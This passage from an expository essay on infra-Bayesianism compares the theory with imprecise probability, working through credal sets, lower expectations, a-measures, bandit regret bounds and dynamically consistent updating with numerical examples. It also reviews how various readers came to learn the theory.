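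The policy has very low regret in every bandit environment. In the worst case, the observations are fair coin flips, so the pattern survives each turn with probability one half and the agent plays the bad action 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 times on average. But if the true environment does alternate, the agent plays the bad action forever. A guarantee that covers every hypothesis the agent considers doesn't limit its regret in an environment just outside them.

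Giving the agent more hypotheses doesn't remove the problem. Matolcsi repeats the construction with a much larger class of environments and a more complicated pattern, based on the square-free numbers (those not divisible by any square larger than one). He considers the example contrived and doubts that training would produce such an agent, but it shows that good performance on the hypotheses doesn't always carry over to the rest of the world.

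A newcomer who had just read Walley's book could fully follow how infra-Bayesianism would use a credal set here, but would still need to learn what regret is, why low regret was supposed to be good enough, and what makes a set of hypotheses learnable. The book Matolcsi used covers these topics directly.

### Whether it is worth the trouble

The mathematician who commented on Demski's advertisement could not tell whether the theory deserved their time without already knowing what it was about. They did not complain that the mathematics was too hard. They were also less excited than before about mathematical work on alignment in general, and suggested that good pay might attract people who were undecided.

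Other readers asked for something shorter. One wanted a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that gave the main insight, even if informally and in less generality. This reader had not read the technical posts but expected a lot of uninteresting material before the good parts. Shimi, who had read them, thought the founders were very good at supplying intuitions. He attributed the difficulty to the complexity of the theory and to links to earlier research that the posts left implicit or mentioned only briefly. The first part of his guide explains those links through results in learning theory, logical induction and Kosoy's 2017 paper on forecasting.

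The older literature could have helped the writers more than the readers. A post that introduced credal sets under their usual name, with a reference, would have prevented some of the confusion in the comments without requiring anyone to study a field. The founders, Diffractor and Vanessa, now agree that the sequence is a poor place to start. In a note added at the top of the introduction, they say that it uses obsolete notation and "is not optimized for pedagogy", and they direct readers to Gelb's sequence.

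Many people tried to fill the gap before Gelb. The forum's index of posts on infra-Bayesianism lists eight attempts to explain the theory between January 2021 and September 2023, including the guides by Shimi, Larsen and Lorxus, the videos, and a non-technical introduction by Matolcsi. It also lists a $500 prize that the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered in March 2023 for an explanation in the language of game theory. Such an explanation would suit a reader who found the adversary who picks the worst distribution the most natural part of the theory. This suggests that the best preparation depends on what a reader already knows, and that imprecise probability is only one possible route into the theory.

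A better explanation would not settle the mathematician's question. Matolcsi had studied the theory closely enough to add examples of his own, and he concluded that the general performance guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak" so far, though he thought the theory might bring a solution closer. He also pointed out that neither ordinary learning theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of irreversible mistakes. For example, if one first move brings permanent success and the other permanent failure, and the results are reversed in a second possible world, no policy does well in both worlds. Infra-Bayesianism does not try to solve this problem, but many real mistakes are irreversible, including those that cause death.

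His verdict dates from early 2023, and Kosoy has since published stronger results for particular games, including the work with Pathak. A newcomer should still want a verdict like his before spending 200 hours. Studying imprecise probability first would not help them reach one, because that field has its own reasons for using credal sets, and those reasons are little evidence of whether infra-Bayesianism will help with alignment.

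### Readers who began nearer to the older field

Self-Embedded Agent defines a credal set correctly in a sentence, derives lower and upper probabilities from it, and then applies them to cases of the writer's own choosing. In one, an opponent reports an event if it happens and leaves the question unresolved if it does not. Another concerns a known oddity in forecasting, that people tend to predict an event sooner when asked for the year by which it will have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of having happened than when asked how likely it is within 10, 20 or 50 years.

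Psychologists usually treat this as a failure of rationality. Self-Embedded Agent suggests that people may hold a set of distributions, with the first wording bringing out the one in which the event comes soonest and the second the one in which it comes latest. Proposing this explanation takes some command of the subject, whether or not it is right. Yet Self-Embedded Agent also writes that Kosoy's infradistributions generalise imprecise probability "in a way that I do not fully understand yet". Knowing credal sets had not been enough for this writer to fully understand the connection, though the post gives no sign of how hard they had tried.

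Wyeth came to imprecise probability by accident. He was working with Hutter on the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations. These add up to less than one, because some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. Wyeth wanted to compute the expected reward of an agent with such probabilities, by analogy with the integral of ordinary probability theory. He says he became obsessed with the analogy and spent months inventing and studying his integral. He then learned that, when no reward is negative and zero is a possible reward, it was the Choquet integral of imprecise probability.

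A small case shows the connection. Suppose the next bit is 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.3, which leaves 0.2 unassigned. Wyeth reads the gap as imprecision. The semimeasure then stands for every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much as it does, a set that the literature calls the core. Here the core contains every distribution in which the probability of 0 lies between 0.5 and 0.7. For a well-behaved semimeasure *ν*, the Choquet integral of a payoff *f* equals its lower expectation over the core:

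$$\int f \, d\nu = \min_{P \in \mathrm{core}(\nu)} E_P[f].$$

If the payoff is 3 for a 0 and zero for a 1, the worst distribution gives 0 a probability of 0.5, and the value is 1.5. An agent that counted the missing probability as worth nothing would get the same value. But if the payoff for a 1 is 1, the worst case is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, while counting the missing probability as worth nothing gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.8. The methods agree in the first case because the lowest payoff is zero, which is why Wyeth needed that condition.

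In the process he proved, for his special case, some results that were about 70 years old. Studying imprecise probability earlier would have saved him time, and his is the only one of the nine accounts that shows this for research. But the benefit would have been to his own project on AIXI. By the time he wrote the post, he could move easily between cores, worst cases and the Choquet integral, and he recognised that infra-Bayesianism used the same ideas, though he reported that he still did not understand Kosoy's framework and notation very well.

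Wyeth was also unconvinced by the maximin rule. He said he was "not a big fan" of imprecise probability theory and saw no obvious philosophical reason to be pessimistic under uncertainty, although he thought there might be a technical one. A commenter offered a practical reason for pessimism. An agent can steer only the parts of the world it can predict, so it should expect the rest to turn out about average, which is worse than what it could have achieved by steering. Someone who studies imprecise probability first may well, like Wyeth, learn the tools without being convinced of the rule, whereas a newcomer who starts with Kosoy learns the rule together with her argument for it.

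### Specialists in imprecise probability

No specialist in imprecise probability appears to have published an account of learning infra-Bayesianism, though mathematicians from other fields have noticed the theory. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared Demski's advertisement on a discussion server for category theorists. He wrote that AI safety had a few very advanced frameworks that few people could understand. He hoped to learn the theory eventually, and thought that category theorists might spot flaws in its abstractions. He described it as an extension of Bayesian decision theory. A mathematician who followed that description would look first for books on decision theory, and might never hear of credal sets.

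*Compositional imprecise probability*, a note on the mathematical writing site LocalCharts, treats the two subjects as one. Its "imprecise probability/infrabayesian" setting represents a prior by a set of probability distributions. Its example is a person in 1903 wondering whether anybody will achieve sustained heavier-than-air flight by the end of the year. The person's set of probabilities might include zero, since flight might need technology a century away. The note is a good short introduction to credal sets, but it shows only that a mathematician can see the two theories as one at the simplest level, and it doesn't describe how anyone learned either.

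*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* cites, in its related work, a 2026 article by Abbas Edalat and colleagues on credal sets and domain theory, a branch of mathematics in which successive partial descriptions approach an ideal object. The infra-Bayesian researchers say that they share the article's interest in finite representations, but that they plan with a-measures, whereas the article uses ordinary probability measures. Appel had written on inframeasures and domain theory in March 2021, so the two lines of work had a common interest five years earlier. The citation doesn't show that Edalat's group knows about infra-Bayesianism, or that anybody has moved from one subject to the other.

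### Who has not written

None of the nine says they took a course in imprecise probability, or read one of its standard books, before learning infra-Bayesianism. Wyeth had re-derived one part of the field, and Self-Embedded Agent does not say where their knowledge of it came from. The accounts therefore show that people have got into infra-Bayesianism without imprecise probability, and that knowing some of it has not always been enough. They don't show how much studying it properly first would speed up or slow down a reader.

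Many more people probably gave up on infra-Bayesianism than the comments suggest. Someone who closes a post after ten minutes has little reason to write about it, and the commenters on Demski's advertisement spoke up because he had raised the subject. Nobody has asked the people who gave up why they did, but some may have lacked only the idea of a set of distributions, in which case a short introduction to credal sets would have kept them reading.

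The successful readers also had help that most newcomers won't have. Shimi had both founders answering questions, Parker and Garrod had Appel as a mentor, and Matolcsi had a scholarship. Gelb was in touch with this group by 2022, when Parker and Garrod thanked her in their announcement, but she didn't begin publishing her sequence until May 2025. These dates don't show how long she took to learn the theory.

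Her sequence may have made some of the complaints outdated. Most of them concern the 2020 posts, and the latest dated account, Wyeth's, appeared a month before her first instalment. A fair test would give half of a group of newcomers with similar mathematical backgrounds a week on credal sets, then set everyone the same problems from Appel's sheet. Nobody has run such a test, and too few people may be learning infra-Bayesianism at any time to make it possible.

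## Which ideas from imprecise probability carry over unchanged?

Before any evidence arrives, a crisp infradistribution is a credal set, so the results in imprecise probability about credal sets at that stage also apply to it. Much less carries over to general infradistributions, but some of the newest papers don't use them and require only a small part of imprecise probability. The definitions only partly settle how much a course in imprecise probability would help with infra-Bayesianism, and readers' accounts cannot settle it.

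### Four properties of a lower expectation

The credal set in this example contains every distribution that gives an event a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. The payoff (10, 0) pays 10 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. At probability *p*, a payoff (*a*, *b*) has an expected value of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. This is a straight line in *p*, so its lowest point is at one end of the interval, and we only need to compare *p* = 0.3 with *p* = 0.45. For (10, 0), the expected values are 3 and 4.5, so the lower expectation is 3. The same comparison gives the other numbers in the table.

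| Property | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | if *f* ≥ *g* everywhere, then $\underline{E}[f] \ge \underline{E}[g]$ | (12, 1) is worth 4.3, and (10, 0) is worth 3 |
| Positively homogeneous | $\underline{E}[\lambda f] = \lambda \underline{E}[f]$ for λ > 0 | (20, 0) is worth 6, twice as much as (10, 0) |
| Additive in constants | $\underline{E}[f + c] = \underline{E}[f] + c$ | (6, −4) is worth −1, which is 3 − 4 |
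| Superadditive | $\underline{E}[f + g] \ge \underline{E}[f] + \underline{E}[g]$ | (0, 10) is worth 5.5, but (10, 0) and (0, 10) together are worth 10, not 8.5 |

Ordinary expected values add exactly, but superadditivity is only an inequality because different distributions can be worst for different payoffs. The payoff (10, 0) has its lowest expected value at *p* = 0.3, while (0, 10) has its lowest at *p* = 0.45. When the same distribution is worst for both payoffs, their values add up. For example, (10, 0) is worth 3, (4, 1) is worth 1.9, and their sum (14, 1) is worth 4.9.

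Homogeneity holds only for positive multipliers. Multiplying (10, 0) by −1 gives (−10, 0), which has its lowest expectation when the event is most likely. Its lower expectation is −4.5, the negative of the upper expectation of (10, 0).

Imprecise probability usually starts from a shorter list of axioms than infra-Bayesianism. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* summarises Walley's theory and gives three axioms for valuing payoffs that can be added together and rescaled. A payoff's value is never below the least it can pay, and the valuation is positively homogeneous and superadditive. Walley calls valuations that satisfy these axioms coherent.

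The other two properties follow in a few lines. If *f* pays at least as much as *g* everywhere, then *f* − *g* never pays less than 0, so

$$\underline{E}[f] \ge \underline{E}[g] + \underline{E}[f-g] \ge \underline{E}[g].$$

For a constant *c*, the axioms make the value of *c* at least *c* and the value of −*c* at least −*c*. Superadditivity keeps the sum of those values at or below the value of 0, which is 0, so *c* must be worth exactly *c*. Applying superadditivity to (*f*) + (*c*), and then to (*f* + *c*) + (−*c*), gives

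$$\underline{E}[f+c] \ge \underline{E}[f] + c \quad\text{and}\quad \underline{E}[f] \ge \underline{E}[f+c] - c,$$

and together these make the two sides equal.

### From prices to sets and back

Coherent valuations and credal sets correspond one to one, and Miranda gives an example of how to move between them. A game show contestant will draw a ball from an urn of green, red and black balls. The green prize pays 10,000 euros for a green ball, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. The black prize pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. The contestant would pay up to 5,000 euros for the green prize and 4,000 for the black prize.

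The matching credal set contains every distribution under which each prize has an expected value of at least its price. The set has four corners, and any payoff has its lowest expected value at one of them. The table gives the expected values at the corners, including those of a new prize that pays 2,000 for green, 3,000 for red and 4,000 for black.

| Probability of green, red, black | Green prize | Black prize | New prize |
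|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,800 |
| 5/9, 0, 4/9 | 5,556 | 4,000 | 2,889 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 |

The lowest entry for each original prize equals the contestant's own price for it, which shows that those prices were coherent. The lowest entry for the new prize is 2,800, so the contestant should be willing to pay up to 2,800 for it.

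The contestant can also find this figure without using the set. Buying one fifth of the black prize at one fifth of its price costs 800 and nets −800 for green, 200 for red and 1,000 for black. The contestant already accepts that trade, and the new prize pays at least 2,800 more than the trade does, whatever the colour. Walley calls this step from old prices to new ones natural extension. Infra-Bayesianism has the same kind of correspondence, between sets of a-measures and functionals on payoffs, and Appel's exercises lead up to it. Readers who have worked through the urn example will find it less strange that a belief can be either a set or a rule for valuing payoffs.

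### The crisp case

As a functional, an infradistribution is a rule *h* that gives each payoff a value. It must be monotone and concave, where concave means that a blend of payoffs is worth at least the same blend of their values. It must also give a sure payoff of 0 the value 0 and a sure payoff of 1 the value 1. Two technical conditions limit how steeply the value can change and how the rule behaves on some infinite sets of outcomes. A crisp infradistribution satisfies one more equation, for every constant *c* and every *a* ≥ 0:

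$$h(c + af) = c + a\,h(f).$$

This equation combines additivity in constants with positive homogeneity. Superadditivity follows from homogeneity and concavity:

$$h(f+g) = 2h\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}f + \tfrac{1}{2}g\right) \ge h(f) + h(g).$$

A crisp infradistribution therefore has all four properties in the table. Conversely, when there are finitely many outcomes, a lower expectation with these properties is a crisp infradistribution. It is monotone, gives the constant payoffs 0 and 1 the values 0 and 1, and is concave because it is superadditive and homogeneous. Raising a payoff by at most *d* everywhere also raises its value by at most *d*, so the value cannot change too steeply. With finitely many outcomes, Walley's lower previsions and crisp infradistributions are therefore the same thing, and somebody who has studied his book already knows the crisp case.

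Some ideas change when the set of outcomes is infinite. Walley's theory assigns a value to every bounded payoff, and it allows probabilities that add up over finitely many disjoint events but not over infinitely many. Infra-Bayesianism values only continuous payoffs and uses ordinary measures. In Walley's theory, someone who knows nothing about a natural number values each payoff at the lowest amount it could pay. This belief is not an infradistribution over the natural numbers, because in an infradistribution some finite set of numbers must account for nearly all of a payoff's value. Under total ignorance, no finite set does. For example, a payoff of 1 on every number is worth 1, but a payoff of 1 on the first million numbers and 0 on the rest is worth 0.

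Sequences of bits cause no such trouble, so an infra-Bayesian agent can still know nothing about the odd bits in Kosoy's example. The difference would matter for reading proofs, but hardly for learning what a credal set is for.

### What the general infradistribution drops

The equation for the crisp case can fail with only two a-measures on a coin toss. The first is a fair coin with constant 0. The second puts mass 0.8 on heads and none on tails, with constant 0.2. The value of a payoff is the smaller of its values under the two. A sure payoff of 0 has value 0 and a sure payoff of 1 has value 1, as the definition requires.

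A payoff of *t* on tails and nothing on heads has value 0.5*t* under the fair coin. Under the other a-measure, its value is 0.2 for every *t*, because that a-measure has zero mass on tails and only the constant remains.

| Payoff on tails | Fair coin, constant 0 | Mass 0.8 on heads, constant 0.2 | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

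A payoff of 1 on tails is worth 0.2, and so is a payoff of 0.4 on tails. Under homogeneity, the smaller payoff would be worth 0.08, so no credal set produces these values.

Superadditivity fails too, because two payoffs of 0.4 on tails are worth 0.2 each, but their sum is also worth only 0.2. Additivity in constants fails as well. A payoff of 0.5 on tails is worth 0.2, and adding a sure 0.5 raises its value to 0.6 rather than 0.7, because the mass is 0.8 and the addition is therefore worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Monotonicity and concavity still hold. Concavity requires only that a payoff scaled down to 0.4 of its size keep at least 0.4 of its value, and in this example the payoff keeps its full value.

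This changes decisions. An agent with this belief prefers a sure 0.25 to a payoff of 1 on tails, but multiplying both amounts by 0.4 makes it prefer 0.4 on tails to a sure 0.1. An agent that applies the maximin rule to a credal set never reverses a preference in this way, because rescaling multiplies the values of both options by the same number. Somebody trained in imprecise probability is used to choosing the unit of utility freely and would have to stop doing so in infra-Bayesianism.

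The constant explains the odd behaviour. One can read the unusual a-measure as a 0.2 chance that the game never starts and the agent receives 1 anyway, and a 0.8 chance that the coin lands heads. Changing the stakes does not affect the 0.2, which is already settled. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* uses the constant in the same way, to record value from histories that an observation has ruled out. Infra-Bayesianism gives up the familiar properties to make updating consistent.

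### Between crisp and general

Some, but not all, of imprecise probability theory still applies to certain infradistributions. Which parts apply depends on which a-measures can be the worst case for some payoff.

| Condition on those a-measures | What the values keep |
|---|---|
| constant 0, any mass | homogeneity and superadditivity |
| mass 1, any constant | additivity in constants |
| mass and constant add up to 1 | homogeneity, when counting losses from 1 instead of gains from 0 |
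| mass 1 and constant 0 | all four properties (the crisp case) |

Any two of the first three conditions together give the crisp case. The coin example satisfies only the condition that mass and constant add up to 1, so switching to losses brings much of the older theory back. Let the loss be 1 minus the payoff. The worst expected loss is then the larger of two numbers, half the loss on heads plus half the loss on tails, or 0.8 times the loss on heads:

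$$\max\left(0.5\,\ell_H + 0.5\,\ell_T,\; 0.8\,\ell_H\right).$$

With the constant gone, doubling every loss doubles the result. A payoff of 1 on tails means a loss of 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and the worst expected loss is 0.8. A payoff of 0.4 on tails means losses of 1 and 0.6, and the worst expected loss is again 0.8. The remaining object is a set of measures, each with a total mass of at most one. This is nearly a credal set, so someone who knows credal sets only has to get used to measures whose total mass can be less than one.

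### What recent work takes from the older field

The newer work on learning mostly takes definitions from imprecise probability and gets its proofs from elsewhere.

| Work | Taken from imprecise probability | Defines it for the reader? | Other mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, journal article, 2025 | credal sets, lower previsions | yes | linear bandits, confidence bounds, zero-sum games |
| Kosoy and Pathak, 2026 | credal sets, worst-case values | yes, in a few lines | linear algebra, ellipsoids, complexity theory |
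| *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026 | credal sets and lower expectations, as a starting point | yes, along with a-measures | reinforcement learning, decision theory |
| Gelb's sequence, from 2025 | credal sets | yes, from first principles | topology, reinforcement learning theory |

Mathematics that needs only credal sets can be described as either imprecise probability or infra-Bayesianism. In *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) presented her thesis to alignment researchers as an infra-Bayesian generalisation of a standard bandit problem. The article version, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, lists "imprecise probability" as a keyword but not "infra-Bayesianism". It cites a 2014 work by Augustin and colleagues for credal sets and lower previsions, but also defines both.

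Kosoy's traffic-light example shows how much imprecise probability a reader needs. The expected total number of trips to the beach or the cinema is fixed, and so is the expected volume of cross-traffic, which passes both intersections. The reward is minus the total time drivers spend at red lights. She assumes no queues, so the probability that a driver meets a red light is the share of time the light is red, and a driver who meets one waits half the red phase on average.

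Suppose that each intersection runs on a 40-second cycle, with 20 seconds of red for beach drivers and 10 for cinema drivers. Beach drivers wait 5 seconds on average and cinema drivers 1.25. Cross-traffic waits an average of 5 seconds at the beach intersection and 11.25 at the cinema intersection. Suppose also that expected leisure traffic is 0.8 in total and expected cross-traffic is 0.4 at each intersection, in units where 1 is the most a road can carry. Cross-traffic adds 0.4 × 16.25 = 6.5 to the expected total wait. Leisure trips add 4 if everybody goes to the beach and 1 if everybody goes to the cinema. The credal set allows any split between the two, so the reward, which is minus the total wait, has a lower expectation of −10.5 and an upper expectation of −7.5.

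The example uses no other imprecise probability, and someone who has read a few pages on credal sets could do that part. The hard part is finding the totals 0.8 and 0.4 while choosing new light settings every day, and imprecise probability offers little help with that.

Kosoy's assumptions take the problem further from the usual textbook cases. She assumes that each credal set restricts only the expected outcome, so the learner can work with points in a finite-dimensional space instead of sets of distributions. She also assumes that equations, not inequalities, define the permitted expected outcomes. For a single event, an equation either fixes the probability or leaves it completely open. This rules out the interval from 0.3 to 0.45, a typical opening example in introductions to imprecise probability. Ellsberg's urn is allowed because "red has probability one third" is an equation.

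The only reason she gives for the restriction is that it makes the regret bound much easier to prove. She adds that simple problems in which each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. A credal set that is easy to understand may therefore be hard to learn, and the four properties don't indicate this difficulty.

The assumption about expected outcomes also lets Kosoy use tools from ordinary bandit theory. In a standard bandit problem, the outcomes of an action all come from the same distribution, whereas here the adversary can change the distribution in every round. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality ensures that an average of outcomes still stays close to the expected values, because it does not require the rounds to be independent. Kosoy's algorithm builds on upper confidence bounds, a standard method in which the learner acts on the most favourable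 estimate that fits its observations.

### Learning a credal set with an ellipsoid

Kosoy and Pathak define a credal set in one sentence, credit Levi and Walley, and then turn to geometry. In their problem, the action and the outcome are both vectors, and under the true hypothesis the action and the expected outcome together satisfy certain linear equations. The learner must discover enough about those equations to choose good actions.

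Their simplest algorithm repeats one action for a block of *n* rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps an ellipsoid of combinations of actions and outcomes that it treats as possible, and enlarges the ellipsoid whenever an average falls outside it. For the next block, it calculates the worst reward the ellipsoid allows for each action and picks the action whose worst reward is highest. Because the ellipsoid starts small, these estimates tend to be optimistic. If an estimate is badly wrong, playing the action produces an average outside the ellipsoid, and enlarging the ellipsoid corrects the estimate.

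An average over *n* rounds has an error of about 1/√*n*, which reduces the total reward over *T* rounds by about *T*/√*n*. The ellipsoid grows only about log *n* times, and each time loses at most one block's reward, so the regret is roughly *n* + *T*/√*n*, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million rounds and blocks of 10,000, each term is 10,000. The full algorithm reduces the regret to about √*T*, or 1,000 here. None of these steps uses a theorem about credal sets.

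Kosoy and Pathak also find credal sets in research that does not use the term. In one line of work on online learning, the adversary may choose only distributions without sharp peaks, which together form a credal set. In another, by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, each hypothesis gives a set of acceptable labels for an object, and the learner has to guess any one of them. The distributions over those labels also form a credal set, of about the simplest kind. Kosoy and Pathak cite another paper by Kosoy as related to this framework.

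### Where credal sets are enough

Credal sets are enough for these bandit problems because each action keeps the same credal set in every round. The learner finds out which set belongs to which action, but it never has to condition a set on evidence and then plan with the result. It also doesn't need a prior over credal sets, because the regret bounds hold for every hypothesis in the class. Someone who wants to work on such bounds, or on how much computation the learner needs, could read a few pages on credal sets and spend the rest of their time on bandits, convex geometry and complexity theory.

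Kosoy hopes to extend the framework to reinforcement learning, where the world has a state that carries over from one round to the next. Adding a state does not by itself require a researcher to abandon credal sets. The result by Tian and colleagues, which Kosoy reads as an infra-Bayesian regret bound, covers problems that have states and restart after each episode. Their bound grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of episodes and requires a finite set of actions. Their proof uses methods from the study of zero-sum games, not a-measures.

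General infradistributions become useful when an agent keeps one belief, revises it as it observes, and must still follow the plan it judged best beforehand. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* works like this even though its test problems have no states. It stores its belief as the corners of a set of a-measures, just as one can describe the contestant's credal set by its four corners. Updating maps straight lines to straight lines and creates no new corners, so the program can ignore the rest of the set.

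The agent combines beliefs either by weighting them, as a Bayesian would, or by keeping them all and using the lowest value any of them gives. If it gives equal weight to the two a-measures in the coin example, the result has mass 0.65 on heads, 0.25 on tails and constant 0.1, so a payoff of 1 on tails is worth 0.35. If it keeps both without weights, the value stays at 0.2. The developers checked that their agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian when each belief contains a single a-measure and the agent always combines beliefs by weighting them.

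The implementation was also tested on Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing a thousand dollars. The agent learns to take only the closed box. In this implementation, environments that respond to an agent's whole policy go beyond the crisp case, so anyone who wants to work on such environments needs a-measures from the beginning. Miranda's survey would still help them with the corners and the worst-case values, but not with the constants in a-measures.

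## Why does the usual way of updating a set of probabilities mislead?

The generalized Bayes rule conditions every distribution in a credal set on the evidence. It gives sensible prices for bets, but an agent that combines it with the maximin rule can abandon its best plan. Kosoy and Appel added the constant to a-measures mainly to prevent this dynamic inconsistency.

### The generalized Bayes rule

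Let *K* be a credal set whose members all give the evidence *A* a positive probability. Under the generalized Bayes rule, the lower expectation of a payoff *f* after the evidence is

$$\underline{E}_K[f \mid A] = \min_{P \in K} E_P[f \mid A].$$

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the standard assumption about learning with sets of probabilities is that each probability in the set is updated separately. In *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning*, Cattaneo (2014) compares the set to a group of Bayesians who decide by unanimity and otherwise do not interact, so each updates alone.

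*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Its credal set gives black a probability of 1/3 and red anything from 1/4 to 5/12, with yellow taking the rest. Somebody draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. If red had probability 1/4, the new probability of black is 1/3 divided by 7/12, or 4/7. If red had probability 5/12, it is 1/3 divided by 3/4, or 4/9. After the announcement, the lower expectation of a bet that pays 1 on black is therefore 4/9, and that of the same bet on red is 3/7.

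These numbers can be read as prices. Suppose the agent agrees before the draw to pay 4/9 for the bet on black, with the deal off if the ball is yellow. The agent then gains 5/9 on black, loses 4/9 on red and breaks even on yellow. In the worst case, when the probability of red is 5/12, the expected gain is 0, and at any higher price it would be negative.

Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, used this kind of reasoning to justify conditioning every distribution in the set. Suppose an agent that knows *A* has happened is indifferent between a bet and a sure amount *y*. Pires requires that, before learning anything, the agent is also indifferent between *y* and a deal that gives it the bet if *A* happens and *y* otherwise. Among agents that apply the maximin rule both before and after the evidence, and whose distributions all give *A* a positive probability, only those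 that condition every distribution meet this requirement. Pires concedes that the rule may look extreme, since it keeps distributions under which the evidence was very unlikely, but thinks a cautious agent should not reject a distribution until it is sure the distribution is wrong.

### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

The requirement covers only deals in which the other branch gives exactly *y*. Diffractor and Vanessa use a small game to show what happens when it gives a different amount. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it receives 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 if not. In REVERSE HEADS, it receives 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent does not know which environment it is in and has no probabilities for them.

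Four plans involve no randomising. As with an interval, only the two ends of the credal set matter for the worst case, and here those ends are the two environments.

| Answer if heads | Answer if tails | Expected payoff in COPY | Expected payoff in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
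| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

A maximin agent plans to say "tails" whatever happens. Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave that a probability of one half, so conditioning leaves the agent as unsure between them as before. Saying "heads" earns a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and the rewards for saying "tails" are swapped. Both answers now have a worst case of 0, although before the flip one of them belonged to a plan worth twice as much as the other.

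A tie is a fairly mild failure, because the agent might still say "tails", but randomising turns it into a definite mistake. The founders leave randomising out of their treatment, partly because it assumes a source of random bits that the environment cannot read. Suppose the agent has such a source, says "tails" with probability *q* when the coin lands heads, and always says "tails" when it lands tails. Its expected payoff is 1 − 0.5*q* in COPY and 0.25 + 0.5*q* in REVERSE HEADS. Both equal 0.625 at *q* = 0.75, and any other *q* lowers one of them.

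After seeing heads and conditioning, the agent expects 1 − *q* in COPY and *q* in REVERSE HEADS, so it now strictly prefers *q* = 0.5. An agent that always reasons this way mixes evenly on heads, and its expected payoff is 0.75 in COPY but only 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Its worst-case expected payoff is a fifth lower than it could have secured, even though it applied the rule correctly.

### Why the plan changes

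The founders call the adversary who picks the worst case Murphy. Before the flip, Murphy has to choose one environment for both sides of the coin. Choosing COPY hurts an agent that says "tails" on heads, but it gives that agent 1 on tails, where REVERSE HEADS would give only 0.5. The better payoff on tails partly makes up for the loss on heads, which is why the best plan leans towards "tails". When the agent conditions on heads, it drops the payoff on tails from its calculation, so nothing offsets the loss from COPY.

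If Murphy could choose a new environment after the coin landed, he would choose REVERSE HEADS on tails, and on heads whichever environment gave the lower reward for the agent's answer. The best plan would then be to mix evenly on heads, which guarantees 0.5, and an agent that updates by conditioning would follow it. The generalized Bayes rule is therefore consistent in this game if the credal set contains every combination of one environment's behaviour on heads with another's on tails. But that credal set represents a different and vaguer belief, and it lowers the guarantee from 0.625 to 0.5. Hanany and Klibanoff report that earlier economists had obtained consistent updating only for a narrow class of beliefs or a restricted class of events.

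### Carrying the other branch along

Diffractor and Vanessa keep the original belief and have the agent remember what it expected from the branch that did not happen. If the agent would have said "tails" on tails, it expected 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from that branch in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Once the coin has landed heads, it adds these amounts to half the reward for each answer. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as in the table of plans, so the agent says "tails".

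The amounts depend on what the agent would have done. Suppose it had foolishly planned to say "heads" on tails. It then expected 0 from tails in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After seeing heads, its worst case is 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails", so "heads" is now the better answer. If it can randomise, it should say "tails" with probability 0.25, where the sensible planner would use 0.75. The two agents have the same belief and the same observation, but they should act differently because they had different plans for tails.

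An a-measure consists of a measure, which records how likely the present branch was, and a constant, which records the payoff expected from the other branches. After heads, COPY becomes a mass of 0.5 with a constant of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS becomes a mass of 0.5 with a constant of 0.25. The agent could stop there, but rescaling is convenient because it makes a sure payoff of 0 worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 worth 1. Subtracting 0.25 from both constants and dividing everything by 0.5 leaves COPY with mass 1 and constant 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS with mass 1 and constant 0. Saying "tails" is now worth 0.5 and saying "heads" is worth 0.

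Kosoy and Appel's general formula does the same for any infradistribution *h*. Let *g* be the payoff that the agent's plan gives when *A* does not happen, and write *f*<sub>A</sub>*g* for the payoff that equals *f* if *A* happens and *g* if it does not. The updated value of *f* is

$$h_{A,g}(f) = \frac{h(f_A g) - h(0_A g)}{Z}, \qquad Z = h(1_A g) - h(0_A g).$$

In terms of sets, the update removes the part of each measure *m* that lies outside *A*, adds the expected value of *g* on that removed part to the constant *b*, and rescales:

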